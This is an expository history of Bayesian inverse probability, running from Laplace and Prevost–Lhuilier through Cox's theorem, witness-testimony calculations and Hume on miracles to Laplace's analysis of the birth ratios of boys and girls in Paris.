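In 1774 Laplace stated his principle without proving it. The proof in the *Analytic Theory* starts from a rule about future events, which is the fifth principle of the *Essay*. The probability of an expected event, given an observed one, is the probability that both happen divided by the probability of the observed one. Laplace applies this to a cause, as if the cause were the event still to come. The remaining steps are those of the modern derivation. Writing p for the prior of a cause, H for its likelihood and S for a sum over all the causes, Laplace obtains

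Hp / S.Hp,

and if the priors are all equal, p cancels and the 1774 principle is left.

Bayes had struggled with this step because his proof followed the value of a ticket through time, and the cause comes before the observation. Laplace's *Théorie analytique des probabilités* proves the product rule by counting equally possible cases, and the count doesn't depend on the order of events. In the two-urn problem, the person picks one of two urns and draws all but one of its four tickets, which makes eight equally possible cases. Five of them give two white tickets and one black, three from A and two from B. The number of cases that have both urn A and this handful is three, whether one looks first at the urn or at the handful.

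This proof needs cases that are equally possible. If they are not, Laplace divides them into smaller cases that are. When urn B has a prior of 3/4, one can count it as three urns with a prior of 1/4 each, and the old principle then gives A the correct probability of 1/3. The equal-cause rule can therefore reach any answer that the general form can, as long as the priors are fractions, but only if one first splits the causes in the right proportions, which the general form requires one to write down.

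The philosopher Pierre Prevost and the mathematician Simon Lhuilier, both from Geneva, published a proof of the 1774 principle before Laplace's treatise appeared. In *Mémoire sur l’art d’estimer la probabilité des causes par les effets* (Prevost and Lhuilier), which the Berlin Academy heard in 1794 and printed in its volume for 1796, they asked whether the principle was an axiom or could be proved. They did not doubt the principle, but much of the theory rested on it, and they suspected that if it was hard to prove, there was a flaw in how mathematicians stated the foundations.

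Their proof puts the likelihoods over a common denominator, which gives 3/4 for urn A and 2/4 for urn B. The numerators count the cases in which each cause produces the event, so after the event there are five possible cases, three of which belong to A. They also illustrate the proof with two dice that have the same number of faces, one with twice as many aces as the other. If somebody throws one of them and gets an ace, the probability is 2/3 that it was the die with more aces and 1/3 that it was the other.

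The count is right only if every ace on every die is equally likely to be the one that came up, which requires that the thrower was equally likely to pick either die. Prevost and Lhuilier mention this condition when they restate Laplace's principle in terms of dice "which one can call equally possible". They leave it out of the theorem itself, which is worded to cover any event with several possible causes, but they proved it only for equally probable causes.

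The omission affects an example in Prevost and Lhuilier's sequel, *Remarques sur l’utilité & l’étendue du principe*. The English physician John Haygarth had argued that when several people escape smallpox together, they have probably not been exposed to it. A mathematical friend reasoned that if one person in twenty is immune, the odds are 19 to 1 that a child who has not caught smallpox in an epidemic was never exposed. Haygarth's French translator objected that if nineteen out of twenty gamblers ruin themselves at faro, it does not follow that a man with his fortune intact has probably never played.

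Prevost and Lhuilier recalculated with two causes. A child who was not exposed is certain to stay healthy, and an exposed child has a 1/20 probability of staying healthy. They concluded that the probability of no exposure is 20/21 for one healthy child, and 8000/8001 for three healthy children who were either all exposed or all unexposed. This corrects the friend's reasoning but not the fault shown by the faro example, because it assumes that exposure and non-exposure were equally probable beforehand. Suppose nine in ten children in the town had been exposed. For one healthy child, the products of prior and likelihood are then 1/10 for no exposure and 9/200 for exposure, so the probability of no exposure falls to 20/29, or about 69%. If the same prior holds for a group of three, the probability is still 8000/8009, so Haygarth's conclusion about groups is much safer than his friend's claim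 about a single child.

In an added note, they considered the case where each child might have been exposed separately. The probability that none of the three was exposed is then (20/21)³, or about 86%, and it falls as the number of children grows. The result therefore depends as much on the choice of hypotheses as on their priors.

The sequel also says that the whole method "supposes an anterior estimation of this same probability". They mean something broader than a need for priors. To apply the calculation to real events, one must already believe that nature will go on behaving as it has, and that the cause that acted before will act again. They thought this belief was an instinct that the calculus could not measure.

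### Two white draws from an urn of two balls

The *Philosophical Essay* illustrates the rule with an urn that holds two balls, each either white or black. Someone draws a ball, puts it back, draws again, and gets white both times. The problem is to find the probability that a third draw will also be white.

Laplace considers an urn of two balls from which two draws, with replacement, have both been white. The urn must hold either one white ball and one black or two white, since two black balls would make this result impossible. Two white draws have a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 from the mixed urn and are certain from the white one. Dividing each likelihood by their sum, 5/4, gives a probability of 1/5 for the mixed urn and 4/5 for the white one.

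For the third draw he uses his seventh principle, which multiplies the posterior of each hypothesis by the probability it gives to the future event, and adds the products. The result is a predictive probability:

1/5 × 1/2 + 4/5 × 1 = 9/10.

Now suppose that whoever filled the urn tossed a fair coin for each ball, adding a white ball for heads and a black one for tails. Two white balls then have a prior probability of 1/4, and one ball of each color has a prior probability of 1/2, since either ball may be the white one.

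| Contents | Likelihood of two whites | Posterior, equal priors | Prior with coins | Posterior with coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two white | 1 | 4/5 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| One of each | 1/4 | 1/5 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Two black | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |

The predictive probability of a third white is 1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3 × 1 = 5/6. The draws and the likelihoods are the same as before, and only the priors have changed.

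The equal-cause rule gives both answers, depending on what one counts as a cause, and the 1774 formula does not specify which causes to count. If the causes are the three possible contents, the probability that both balls are white is 4/5. If one tells the balls apart and counts four colorings (white-white, white-black, black-white and black-black), the likelihoods are 1, 1/4, 1/4 and 0, and the probability is 2/3.

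A few pages earlier in the *Essay*, Laplace corrects Jean d'Alembert for a mistake of this type. D'Alembert wanted the probability of at least one head in two throws of a coin. He treated three cases as equally possible (heads on the first throw, tails then heads, and two tails) and got 2/3. Laplace replies that heads on the first throw has probability 1/2 and the other cases 1/4 each, so the answer is 3/4. By the same reasoning, a mixed pair of balls should count double if a coin decided the color of each ball. In stating the urn problem, Laplace does not mention coins, so his 4/5 is not an arithmetic error, but he also does not state that the three possible contents are equally probable.

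With two balls, the difference in priors has the same effect as one white draw. After three white draws, the person who knows about the coins gives the white urn a probability of 4/5, as Laplace did after two, and after ten draws both probabilities are above 0.998. The predictions differ more when the urn is larger. Prevost and Lhuilier worked out the equivalent problem for a die with n faces and an unknown number of aces. After two aces in two throws, with every number of aces equally probable, the probability of a third is 3(n+1)/(4n+2). For n = 2 this is Laplace's 9/10. The table compares this formula with the result when a coin decides the color of each ball.

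| Number of balls | Third white, all compositions equally probable | Third white, colors decided by coins |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.900 | 0.833 |
| 10 | 0.786 | 0.591 |
| 100 | 0.754 | 0.510 |

If coin flips determined the color of each of 100 balls, close to half of them are almost certainly white, even after two white draws. If instead every number of white balls from 0 to 100 is equally probable before the draws, two white draws are strong evidence that most of the balls are white.

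Laplace gives another case in the *Analytic Theory*, which he calls a paradox. An urn holds four balls of unknown colors, and the first draw is white. He compares the chance that the next draws will all be black with the same chance for an urn known to hold two white balls and two black. A run of up to five black balls is more likely from the urn with two of each, as one would expect, since the white draw suggests that the unknown urn has more white balls than black. A run of six or more is more likely from the unknown urn.

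After the white draw, there is a 1/10 probability that three of the four balls in the unknown urn are black. Such an urn gives six blacks in a row with probability (3/4)⁶, or about 0.178. This composition alone therefore contributes 0.0178 to the unknown urn's probability of six blacks, more than the 1/64, or 0.0156, for the urn with two of each color. These figures assume that the five possible compositions were equally probable before the draw. If coin tosses decided the colors instead, the unknown urn would already be more likely than the other to give a run of four or more blacks.

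### How Laplace's formula got Bayes's name

In the historical chapter of the *Essay*, Laplace credits Bayes with an ingenious though rather awkward method for finding the probability that an unknown chance lies within given limits. He says that he himself set out the principles of the general theory some years later. Todhunter likewise credits Bayes with beginning the inquiry and Laplace with stating the principle in its lasting form. Kuusela (2012) describes inverse probability as mainly Laplace's creation.

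Prevost and Lhuilier wrote in 1794 that Laplace was the first to state the principle clearly, and that Bayes and Price had applied calculation to causes without stating what justified it. Two years later they classed Bayes's problem with those in which one reasons only from a known cause to its effects. That is a mistake, since in Proposition 9 Bayes infers the unknown chance from observed successes and failures.

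Someone may have solved the problem even earlier. In 1749 the English philosopher David Hartley wrote that an "ingenious friend" had shown him a solution of the inverse problem, which he described in terms very close to Bayes's. Stigler examined the candidates in a 1983 article, *Who Discovered Bayes's Theorem?*, and half-seriously used the theorem to give odds of three to one that the discoverer was the Cambridge mathematician Nicholas Saunderson rather than Bayes. The evidence is slight, and Hartley described only the problem of the table, without Laplace's list of causes.

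Nineteenth-century readers mostly learned the rule from Laplace's successors. Poisson presented it in an 1837 book on the probability of court judgments. De Morgan's *An Essay on Probabilities* (1838) explained Laplace's methods in English, partly for readers interested in life insurance. Jevons's widely read 1874 textbook left out the priors, long after Laplace had added them.

The French mathematician and economist Antoine Augustin Cournot was probably the first to name the rule after Bayes. His *Exposition de la théorie des chances et des probabilités* (1843) uses the phrase "règle de Bayes" for Laplace's 1774 principle that the probabilities of causes are proportional to the probabilities they give to the observed events. Cournot accepted the rule where the causes had real frequencies, as when someone picks an urn at random from a known collection. Where equal priors expressed only ignorance,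 however, he thought the rule could be used to set the terms of a fair bet but not to learn anything about the world.

The English phrase "Bayes's theorem" was in use by the 1860s. Fienberg found that the adjective "Bayesian" came into use around 1950. His earliest example is from Fisher, who opposed the method.

### Cox's derivation from degrees of plausibility

Laplace's proof depends on counting equally possible cases. A doctor judging whether a diagnosis is plausible, or a historian judging whether a letter is genuine, usually has no such cases to count. In *Probability, Frequency and Reasonable Expectation* (1946), the American physicist Richard Cox asked whether degrees of plausibility must obey the same rules even without such cases.

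Cox assumes that the plausibility of a statement, given some information, is a single real number. He requires that the plausibility of "A and B" depend only on the plausibility of A and on the plausibility of B given A. In his example, one judges whether an athlete can run to a distant place and back by judging whether he can get there and whether he can run back once there. Cox also requires that the plausibility of "not A" depend only on that of A.

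Let F be the unknown function that combines the two numbers, so that the plausibility of "A and B" is F(x, y), where x is the plausibility of A and y is that of B given A. Add a third statement C, whose plausibility given A and B is z. One can combine A with B first and then bring in C, or combine B with C first and then bring in A. Both routes lead to the plausibility of "A and B and C", so

F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z)).

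This functional equation, the associativity equation, rules out many ways of combining plausibilities. Averaging, for example, fails because with x = 1 and y = z = 0, the left side is 1/4 and the right side is 1/2. Multiplication and addition both satisfy the equation.

Cox proved that, if F is smooth enough, every solution is multiplication on some scale. There is a function g that relabels the degrees of plausibility so that

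g(F(x, y)) = g(x) × g(y).

We can see why by combining some degree a below certainty with itself repeatedly. The equation makes the grouping irrelevant, so combining m copies of a with n copies always gives the degree for m + n copies. We can therefore assign 1/2 to a, 1/4 to two copies, 1/8 to three copies, and so on. If F is continuous and increasing, some degree also gives a when combined with itself, and we assign it the square root of 1/2. Repeating this fills in the scale, on which combining degrees means multiplying their numbers.

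After the relabeling, the plausibility of "A and B" is the plausibility of A times that of B given A. The inverse rule follows from this product rule without counting any cases. Cox also used his requirement on "not A" to show that a further choice of scale makes the plausibilities of A and not-A add to 1, and the denominator of the inverse rule then follows.

The computer scientist Joseph Halpern found a gap in the argument. *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (1999) describes twelve possibilities whose degrees of plausibility meet Cox's requirements, with a smooth and increasing F. Yet no relabeling can turn those degrees into probabilities. The possibilities form four groups of three, and nearly all the degrees come from ordinary weights.

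| Weights in the group | Plausibility of the first two, within the group | Plausibility of the first, given the first two | Plausibility of the first, within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 6 | 5/11 | 3/5 | 3/11 |
| 5, 6, 8 | 11/19 | 5/11 | 5/19 |
| 3, 8, 8 | 11/19 | 3/11 | 3/19 |
| 3, 2, 14 | 5/19 | 3/5 | slightly off 3/19 |

Each row fixes one value of F. The degrees 11/19, 5/11 and 3/5 can be combined in two ways. Combining 11/19 with 5/11 first gives 5/19, by the second row, and combining that with 3/5 gives the altered value in the last row. Combining 5/11 with 3/5 first gives 3/11, by the first row, and combining 11/19 with that gives exactly 3/19, by the third. The two results differ, so F is not associative. A relabeling that turned F into multiplication would therefore have to give the same number to two different degrees.

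Yet Halpern's example violates none of Cox's requirements. Cox's argument for the equation needs three statements A, B and C whose plausibilities are 11/19, 5/11 and 3/5 in turn, and Halpern's twelve possibilities contain no such statements. A finite set supplies only finitely many triples of plausibilities, and F can violate the equation everywhere else.

Defenders of Cox reply that F is meant to be a general rule for reasoning, not a rule for one list of twelve possibilities. The mathematician Jeff Paris had already stated the missing assumption in a 1994 textbook, which is that for any three degrees, there are three statements with plausibilities as close to them as one likes. Stefan Arnborg and Gunnar Sjödin proposed instead that a person must always be able to refine a model by adding new distinctions. Someone could add a few spins of a roulette wheel to Halpern's example to create statements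 with the missing degrees. The two groupings would then give one statement two different plausibilities. Halpern answered in *Cox's Theorem Revisited* (1999) that the assumptions that rescue the theorem are strong and arguably not natural, since someone reasoning about a finite set of possibilities may have no use for infinitely many degrees.

The reply is convincing if one wants a single rule for every problem, because one cannot then exclude the roulette wheel in advance. But it does not answer an objection to Cox's starting point. In a theory Shafer developed in the 1970s, a person with no evidence about A can give low degrees of belief to both A and not-A. Someone who knows nothing about the two-ball urn could therefore put no belief in either "two white" or its denial. Cox rules this out by requiring that the plausibility of A determine that of not-A.

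Cox's requirements also do not determine the priors. Laplace's 4/5 for two white balls and the 2/3 assigned by the person who knows about the coins both satisfy all the requirements.

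## A witness reports a drawing: several hypotheses with unequal priors

In the urn problems so far, the person doing the calculation knew which balls came out. But people often know of an event only because someone told them, and that person may be lying. In the *Philosophical Essay*, Laplace treats the report itself as the observation. He uses his sixth principle, in the form for causes with unequal prior probabilities, to find the probability that the report is true.

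Someone draws a ticket from an urn of 1,000 tickets numbered 1 to 1,000, and a witness announces that it was number 79. Past experience shows that this witness tells the truth nine times in ten, so the hypothesis that he is truthful has a prior of 9/10 and the hypothesis that he is lying has a prior of 1/10. If he is truthful, he announces 79 only if that ticket was drawn, which has probability 1/1,000. If he is lying, another ticket was drawn, which has probability 999/1,000, and he chose 79 from the 999 numbers that were not drawn. Laplace assumes that a liar has no reason to prefer one false number to another, so this choice has probability 1/999, and the likelihood of the announcement is 999/1,000 × 1/999 = 1/1,000. Since the two likelihoods are equal, the posterior probabilities equal the priors, and the probability that 79 was drawn is 9/10.

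Suppose instead that the urn holds 999 black balls and one white ball, and the same witness reports that the white one came out. If he is truthful, the likelihood of this report is again 1/1,000. If he is lying, a black ball came out and his only possible lie is "white", so the likelihood is 999/1,000. The products of prior and likelihood are 9/10,000 and 999/10,000, so the probability that the ball was white is 9/1,008, or just under 1%.

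Before the report, ticket 79 and the white ball were equally improbable. The results differ because a lying witness can name many wrong numbers but only one wrong color, as a count of 10,000 typical drawings shows.

| | Number 79 | White ball |
|---|---|---|
| Drawings in which it comes out | 10 | 10 |
| True reports of it | 9 | 9 |
| Lies when something else comes out | 999 | 999 |
| Lies that name it | 1 | 999 |
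| Share of reports of it that are true | 9/10 | 9/1,008 |

Laplace concludes that a lie becomes more probable as the reported event becomes more extraordinary. If only one of a million balls is white, the probability that a report of white is true falls to 9/1,000,008. But a report of number 79 would still be true with probability 9/10 if there were a million tickets. A low prior therefore makes a report doubtful only when the witness would also be fairly likely to make the same report if it were false.

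A motive for lying can have this effect even with numbered tickets. Suppose the witness has bet on 79 and, if he lies, names that number with probability 1/9. The probability that 79 came out is then 9/120, or 7.5%. If the bet also makes him certain to tell the truth when 79 comes out, the probability rises only to 10/121, or about 8.3%.

### Lies and mistakes

So far the witness has always known which color was drawn. Laplace next allows for mistakes, which gives four hypotheses, since the witness may or may not be lying and may or may not be mistaken. With only two colors, a witness who is both lying and mistaken reports the right one by accident.

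The table applies this to the urn with 999 black balls, for a witness who lies one time in ten and, independently, misperceives the color one time in ten.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of "white" | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, not mistaken | 0.81 | 0.001 | 0.0045 |
| Honest, mistaken | 0.09 | 0.999 | 0.4977 |
| Lying, not mistaken | 0.09 | 0.999 | 0.4977 |
| Lying, mistaken | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |

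The ball was white under the first and last hypotheses, so the probability of white is about 0.0045, half of what it was when the witness could not be mistaken. The report is almost certainly false, but it does not show whether the witness lied or made a mistake.

For any number of black balls b, let r be the total prior of the first and last hypotheses, which is the probability that the witness names the right color. The general form then reduces to

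P(white | report of white) = r / [r + b(1 − r)].

If r is 1/2, this equals 1/(b + 1), the prior probability of white. The report leaves the probability unchanged because the witness is no more reliable than a guess.

### Is truthfulness a fixed number?

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill objected to this whole way of judging witnesses. He thought that nobody could measure the average truthfulness of mankind or of any class of people, and that such an average would be a poor guide to one witness anyway. In his view, a sensible person looks at whether the witness's story is consistent, how he stands up to cross-examination, and what he has to gain.

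Venn agreed with the conclusion but thought that part of the argument would also rule out using average lifespans, which insurers do successfully even though people's lifespans vary as widely as their honesty. The difference, he argued, is that an insurer soon runs out of relevant facts about a customer, while anyone who listens to a witness learns things that matter far more than the average. Relying on the average for a witness would be like using a mortality table to estimate how long a soldier in the middle of a battle will live.

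Mill also objected to the white-ball calculation in particular. Laplace uses the same 9/10 for both urns, but a messenger who gets one lottery number in ten wrong might make fewer than one mistake in a thousand if he only had to say whether a ball was black or white. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the formula above gives the white ball a probability of exactly 1/2 instead of 9/1,008.

In another of Mill's examples, one man dies in a regiment of 999 Englishmen and one Frenchman, and a witness reports that it was the Frenchman. This is as improbable beforehand as drawing the white ball, but we would believe it as readily as a report that it was John Thompson, one of the Englishmen. A witness who was lying or confused could have named any of the other men, so the case resembles the numbered tickets.

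These objections concern the rule's likelihoods, not the rule itself. The likelihoods depend on the question as well as the witness, so we cannot measure a person's truthfulness on one kind of question and apply the figure to every other kind.

### Several witnesses

If one report of white is not enough, more witnesses may help. Suppose k people watch the drawing, each names the right color nine times in ten, and all report white. Each report is nine times as probable if the ball was white as if it was black. The prior odds on white are 1 to 999, so the posterior odds are 9ᵏ to 999.

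| Witnesses who report white | Probability of white |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 |
| 2 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.98 |

Agreement about a number is much stronger evidence. Laplace imagines two witnesses, one truthful nine times in ten and the other seven times in ten, who both report that number 2 was drawn from an urn of 100 tickets. The probability that they are right is 2,079/2,080, because two liars would have to choose the same false number. If the urn holds only two tickets, two liars must agree, and the probability falls to 21/22. Laplace also requires that the witnesses have no secret agreement.

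Multiplying the likelihoods requires the reports to be independent given each hypothesis, meaning that if the hypothesis is true, learning what one witness said does not change the probability of what the other will say. In the white-ball problem, this must hold both if the ball was white and if it was black. The reports need not be independent before the color is known, and they aren't, because one report of white makes white more probable and so makes a second report of white more probable.

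Agreement among witnesses is much weaker evidence when they share a source of error. Suppose that in one drawing out of twenty a trick of the light makes everyone name the wrong color, and that otherwise each witness errs independently one time in nineteen. Each witness is still right nine times in ten overall. But four reports of white give white a probability of only 1.5%, compared with 87% when all errors are independent, and no number of unanimous witnesses can raise it above 1.6%.

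A story becomes less reliable as it passes from one witness to the next. If it passes through twenty people in turn, each truthful nine times in ten, the probability that it comes through every telling unchanged is 0.9²⁰, or less than 1/8. Laplace compares this to looking at an object through more and more panes of glass. For a numbered ticket drawn from an urn, the probability that the last report is right falls toward the prior probability of the reported number as the chain gets longer.

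### Independence given a hypothesis and given its denial

With two colors, "not white" means "black", so there are only two cases to check for independence. With three or more hypotheses, ruling out one leaves several others, and observations that are independent given each hypothesis may not be independent given only that one of them is false.

The three urns from the first section illustrate this. Draws with replacement from any one urn are independent. But if we know only that the experimenter is not using urn 1, urn 2 is twice as probable as urn 3, and the probability of two white balls is

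2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 9/16 = 17/48.

The probability of one white ball was 7/12, and squaring it gives 49/144, slightly less than 17/48. The draws are not independent because a first white ball makes urn 3, which has the most white balls, more probable. The error grows with the number of draws. For ten white balls in a row, the correct likelihood of "not urn 1" is 0.0194, while (7/12)^10 is 0.0046.

In the 1970s, the designers of PROSPECTOR, a computer program for mineral exploration, used the odds form of the rule and assumed that pieces of evidence were independent both given a hypothesis and given its denial. In 1981 Edwin Pednault, Steven Zucker and L. V. Muresan claimed to have proved that this could not work with more than two hypotheses, exactly one of which is true. If both kinds of independence held for every hypothesis, they argued, no evidence could change the probability of any of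 them.

Glymour (1985), in *Independence Assumptions and Bayesian Updating*, refuted the theorem with a small example. Three hypotheses each have a prior of 1/3. The first piece of evidence has probability 1/2 whichever hypothesis is true, and the second occurs if and only if the first hypothesis is true. Both kinds of independence hold, but the second piece of evidence makes the first hypothesis certain. Glymour traced the mistake to an algebraic error in an earlier paper that Pednault and his colleagues had relied on. He left open whether their theorem would hold if no evidence could rule out a hypothesis.

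Johnson (1985), in *Independence and Bayesian Updating Methods*, showed that it would not. If we change the probabilities of the second piece of evidence under the three hypotheses in Glymour's example from 1, 0 and 0 to 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, both kinds of independence still hold, and the evidence still changes the probabilities of the hypotheses. But Johnson also proved a weaker version of the theorem, that at most one piece of evidence can change the probability of any given hypothesis.

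The proof is short. Let h be the prior of a hypothesis H. Let e₁ and e₂ be the overall probabilities of two pieces of evidence E₁ and E₂, and let a and b be their probabilities given H. If E₁ and E₂ are independent given H and given not-H, then

P(E₁ and E₂)(1 − h) − abh = e₁e₂ − e₁bh − e₂ah.

There is one such equation for each of the n hypotheses, and adding them all up gives

(n − 2) P(E₁ and E₂) = (n − 2) e₁e₂.

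With two hypotheses, both sides are zero and nothing follows. With three or more, P(E₁ and E₂) must equal e₁e₂. Putting this into the first equation and simplifying leaves

(e₁ − a)(e₂ − b) = 0.

At least one of the two pieces of evidence is therefore exactly as probable given H as it is overall, so it cannot change the probability of H.

Johnson's four-hypothesis example shows what is still possible. Each hypothesis has a prior of 1/4.

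| | H₁ | H₂ | H₃ | H₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of E₁ | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Probability of E₂ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

E₁ changes only the probabilities of H₁ and H₂, and E₂ changes only those of H₃ and H₄, so a geologist could never combine several clues to support one kind of deposit.

Johnson keeps the assumption of independence given each hypothesis but drops the assumption of independence given its denial. Suppose that two instruments measure the same unknown quantity, with separate errors. Their readings are independent given the exact value, but not given only that the value isn't 20, because both will probably be close to whatever the value is. The general form requires only independence given each hypothesis. It multiplies likelihoods within each hypothesis and then adds up the products, so it gives the correct 17/48 for the urns.

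### Hume and Price on miracles

Hume's essay on miracles, a section of *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* first published in 1748 (Hume, 1902), considers a report that a dead man has come back to life. Hume asks whether it would be more miraculous for this to have happened or for the testimony to be false, and he will "always reject the greater miracle". Uniform experience counts against the dead returning to life, while people often deceive others or are mistaken. In terms of the general form, Hume holds that a miracle has a tiny prior, and that the probability of a report when no miracle has happened is much larger than that prior.

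In *Four Dissertations* (1767), Price answered that slight testimony overcomes enormous odds every day. A newspaper that is right two times in three may report that lightning has killed a man or that a woman has had triplets. Such events are much rarer than the newspaper's errors, but six of every nine such stories will be true. The odds against a lottery coming out in any particular order are immense, yet we believe an ordinary report of the result. Earman's *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000) reprints Price's dissertation and largely takes his side against Hume.

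The lottery argument is sound, for the same reason that the witness was believable about number 79. But Price extends it to drawing a black ball in the dark from a heap of 100 black and white balls. He says that if a witness who errs one time in ten reports a black ball, the odds are nine to one that the ball was black, whether the heap has 33 black balls, ten or one. If the witness names the wrong color one time in ten, the general form gives probabilities of 0.82, 0.50 and 0.08. Price's answer is right only if, for every heap, nine out of ten reports of a black ball are true. A report of black would then have to be about 18 times as probable when the ball is black as when it is white in the first heap, and 891 times as probable in the last.

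Price thought that the nature of an event can affect whether we believe a report of it. If we hear that the first ticket drawn in a lottery was number 1500, we believe it, but if we hear that it was number 1, we hesitate, because someone might invent that to cause surprise. Price also thought we would doubt a man who knew of a bet on the winning number, but not a stranger who brought the same news without knowing of the bet. Laplace's example of the interested witness makes the same point with arithmetic. Price also argued that there was little more reason to doubt the apostles' honesty about miracles than about ordinary events. Here he and Hume disagreed about a likelihood, the probability that people would report a miracle that had not happened.

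They also disagreed about the prior. Earman argues that Hume's account of induction gives a law of nature probability 1 when experience has been uniform. An exception to the law then has a prior of zero, and multiplying zero by any likelihood gives zero. By that standard, an Indian prince who had never seen water freeze could not have believed in ice, however many travelers described it, and scientists could never discover an exception to an accepted law. If the prior is above zero, strong enough testimony can make the exception probable.

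Laplace's view was closer to Hume's. Some authors had argued that if one reliable witness saw a man dead two weeks ago and another saw him alive yesterday, we should believe both, since neither reports anything unusual. Laplace replied with an example of two urns, one holding a million white balls and the other a million black ones. Someone moves a ball from one urn to the other, then draws a ball from the second urn. One witness says the first ball was white, and another says the second ball was white. If both are right, a white ball was put among a million black ones and then drawn out. If each witness is right nine times in ten, the probability of this is 81/18,000,082, or about one in 222,000, so it is far more probable that one of them is wrong.

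Earman's main complaint is that Hume's test is either trivial or mistaken. If it means that we should believe in a miracle only when, given the testimony, it is more probable than not, it is true but trivial. Hume also says that even when the testimony outweighs the opposing evidence, we must subtract the weight of that evidence. Earman objects that this counts the opposing evidence twice, since the posterior probability already includes it.

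Gillies (1991), in *A Bayesian proof of a humean principle*, gave a more useful version of the test, which follows from the axioms. For testimony to make a miracle more probable than not, the miracle's prior must be greater than the prior probability that it will not happen and the witness will report it anyway. This version distinguishes Laplace's two cases, which both have a prior of 1/1,000. The report of number 79 passes because the probability of a false report is 1/10,000, while the report of the white ball fails because that probability is 999/10,000.

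Earman points out, though, that passing this test is not enough, although Hume seems to say it is. Suppose a witness reports the white ball only one time in five when it is drawn, and falsely reports it once in 2,000 drawings of black. A report of white from this witness passes Gillies's test, but the probability that the ball is white is still only 0.29.

In the second part of the essay, Hume claims that no miracle in history has had enough witnesses with the good sense, education and integrity to rule out delusion. He also warns that religious enthusiasm encourages false reports. Earman dismisses the warning as a platitude that everyone in the debate already accepted. In *Earman on Hume on Miracles*, Millican (2013) defends Hume against what he calls an "abusive and merciless attack".

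Even if it is a platitude, this part of Hume's case can decide the result. Earman uses a prior of 10⁻²⁰ for a miracle as an illustration. If each witness is nine times as likely to report the miracle when it happened as when it did not, and the reports are independent given either hypothesis, 21 witnesses are enough to make the miracle slightly more probable than not. But if there is one chance in a million that a shared delusion or a conspiracy would lead all of them to report it, the miracle's probability cannot rise above about 10⁻¹⁴, however many witnesses there are.

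## Births of boys and girls in Paris: a continuous range of hypotheses

In 1781 Laplace asked how probable it was that a birth in Paris was really more likely to be a boy than a girl. This question involved infinitely many hypotheses, whereas the witness problems had two or four. From 1745 to 1770, the Paris registers recorded 251,527 births of boys and 241,945 of girls, a ratio of about 105 to 101. In some small places in France, girls had outnumbered boys over four or five years, but that could easily happen by chance among four or five hundred births.

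### From sums to integrals

Let x be the chance that a birth in Paris is a boy. Every value of x from 0 to 1 is a hypothesis, and with so many hypotheses we cannot list a probability for each. Instead we use a density, which is a curve whose area over any interval equals the probability that x lies in that interval. If f(x) is the prior density and L(x) is the likelihood of x, the general form becomes

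f(x|E) = f(x)L(x) / ∫₀¹ f(u)L(u) du.

An integral replaces the sum, as it did for Bayes's table. A density can be greater than 1 because it is not a probability. With a uniform prior, the posterior density for Paris reaches about 560 at its peak, but the peak is so narrow that the total area under the curve is still 1.

For p boys and q girls, the likelihood is again proportional to x^p(1−x)^q. Laplace used a uniform prior, f(x) = 1. He reasoned that we can learn about the ratio of boys to girls only from observation, so we must treat all values of x as equally probable beforehand.

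He did not think the method depended on this choice. Later in the same memoir he multiplies the likelihood by a function that weights the values of x unequally. *Mémoire sur les approximations des formules*, a sequel printed in 1786, again allows any prior function. Laplace therefore had the general form for a continuous unknown some thirty years before he added unequal causes to his list of principles. The sequel also explains that one can keep the uniform prior and treat the extra function as the likelihood of an earlier, independent observation. For example, a prior proportional to x⁵⁰⁰(1−x)⁵⁰⁰ has the same effect as a uniform prior followed by 1,000 earlier births, half of them boys.

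### Calculating the area below one half

The probability that x is 1/2 or less is the area under x^p(1−x)^q from 0 to 1/2, divided by the area from 0 to 1. With exponents near 250,000, nobody could work out these areas by expanding the powers. Laplace found good approximations to both.

The curve peaks at x = p/(p+q), or about 0.5097, and rises steeply at 1/2, where its relative rate of growth is 2(p−q), or 19,164. If a curve always grew at the same relative rate, the area to the left of any point would be the height at that point divided by the rate. The area below 1/2 is therefore close to the height at 1/2 divided by 19,164. Laplace obtained this as the first term of a series by integrating by parts repeatedly. The second term lowers the result by about 1/200. He also showed that the first term alone is too large and the sum of the first two is too small, which gave him a bound on the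 error.

The whole area is p!q!/(p+q+1)!, and for the factorials he used Stirling's approximation. The result is nearly the height of the peak multiplied by √(2πx̂(1−x̂)/n), where n is the number of births and x̂ is the observed share of boys. For Paris this factor is 0.001784. The height at 1/2 is only 3.94 × 10⁻⁴¹ of the height at the peak, so the probability that x is 1/2 or less is

3.94 × 10⁻⁴¹ / (19,164 × 0.001784) ≈ 1.15 × 10⁻⁴².

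Laplace's own figure is 1.1521 × 10⁻⁴², which he noted was slightly too large. He concluded that the greater chance of a boy was "as certain as any other moral truth".

The memoir then gives a method for other likelihoods with a single sharp peak. Near the peak, the logarithm of such a curve is close to a parabola, so the curve is close to a normal curve, whose area is known. Statisticians still use this approximation and call it Laplace's method.

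### London, Naples and a small town in Burgundy

The two memoirs compare Paris with other places.

| Place | Period | Boys | Girls | Share of boys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | 1664–1758 | 737,629 | 698,958 | 51.35% |
| Kingdom of Naples, without Sicily | 1774–1782 | 782,352 | 746,821 | 51.16% |
| Paris | 1745–1770 | 251,527 | 241,945 | 50.97% |
| Viteaux, Burgundy | five years | 203 | 212 | 48.92% |

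To compare London with Paris, Laplace needed two unknowns, the chance in each city that a birth is a boy. A hypothesis is then a pair of values, or a point in a square, and its likelihood is the product of the likelihoods for the two cities. He integrated this product over the part of the square where London's chance is lower and divided by the integral over the whole square. The probability that a boy was less likely in London than in Paris came to 1/410,458.

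The correct figure is about 1/368,000. Laplace's logarithm of 989,156, the number of boys in both cities together, is wrong in the eighth decimal place, and the calculation multiplies that error by 989,156. The mistake does not change his conclusion that some cause favored boys more in London than in Paris. He suggested that the cause might be the climate or the mothers' diet.

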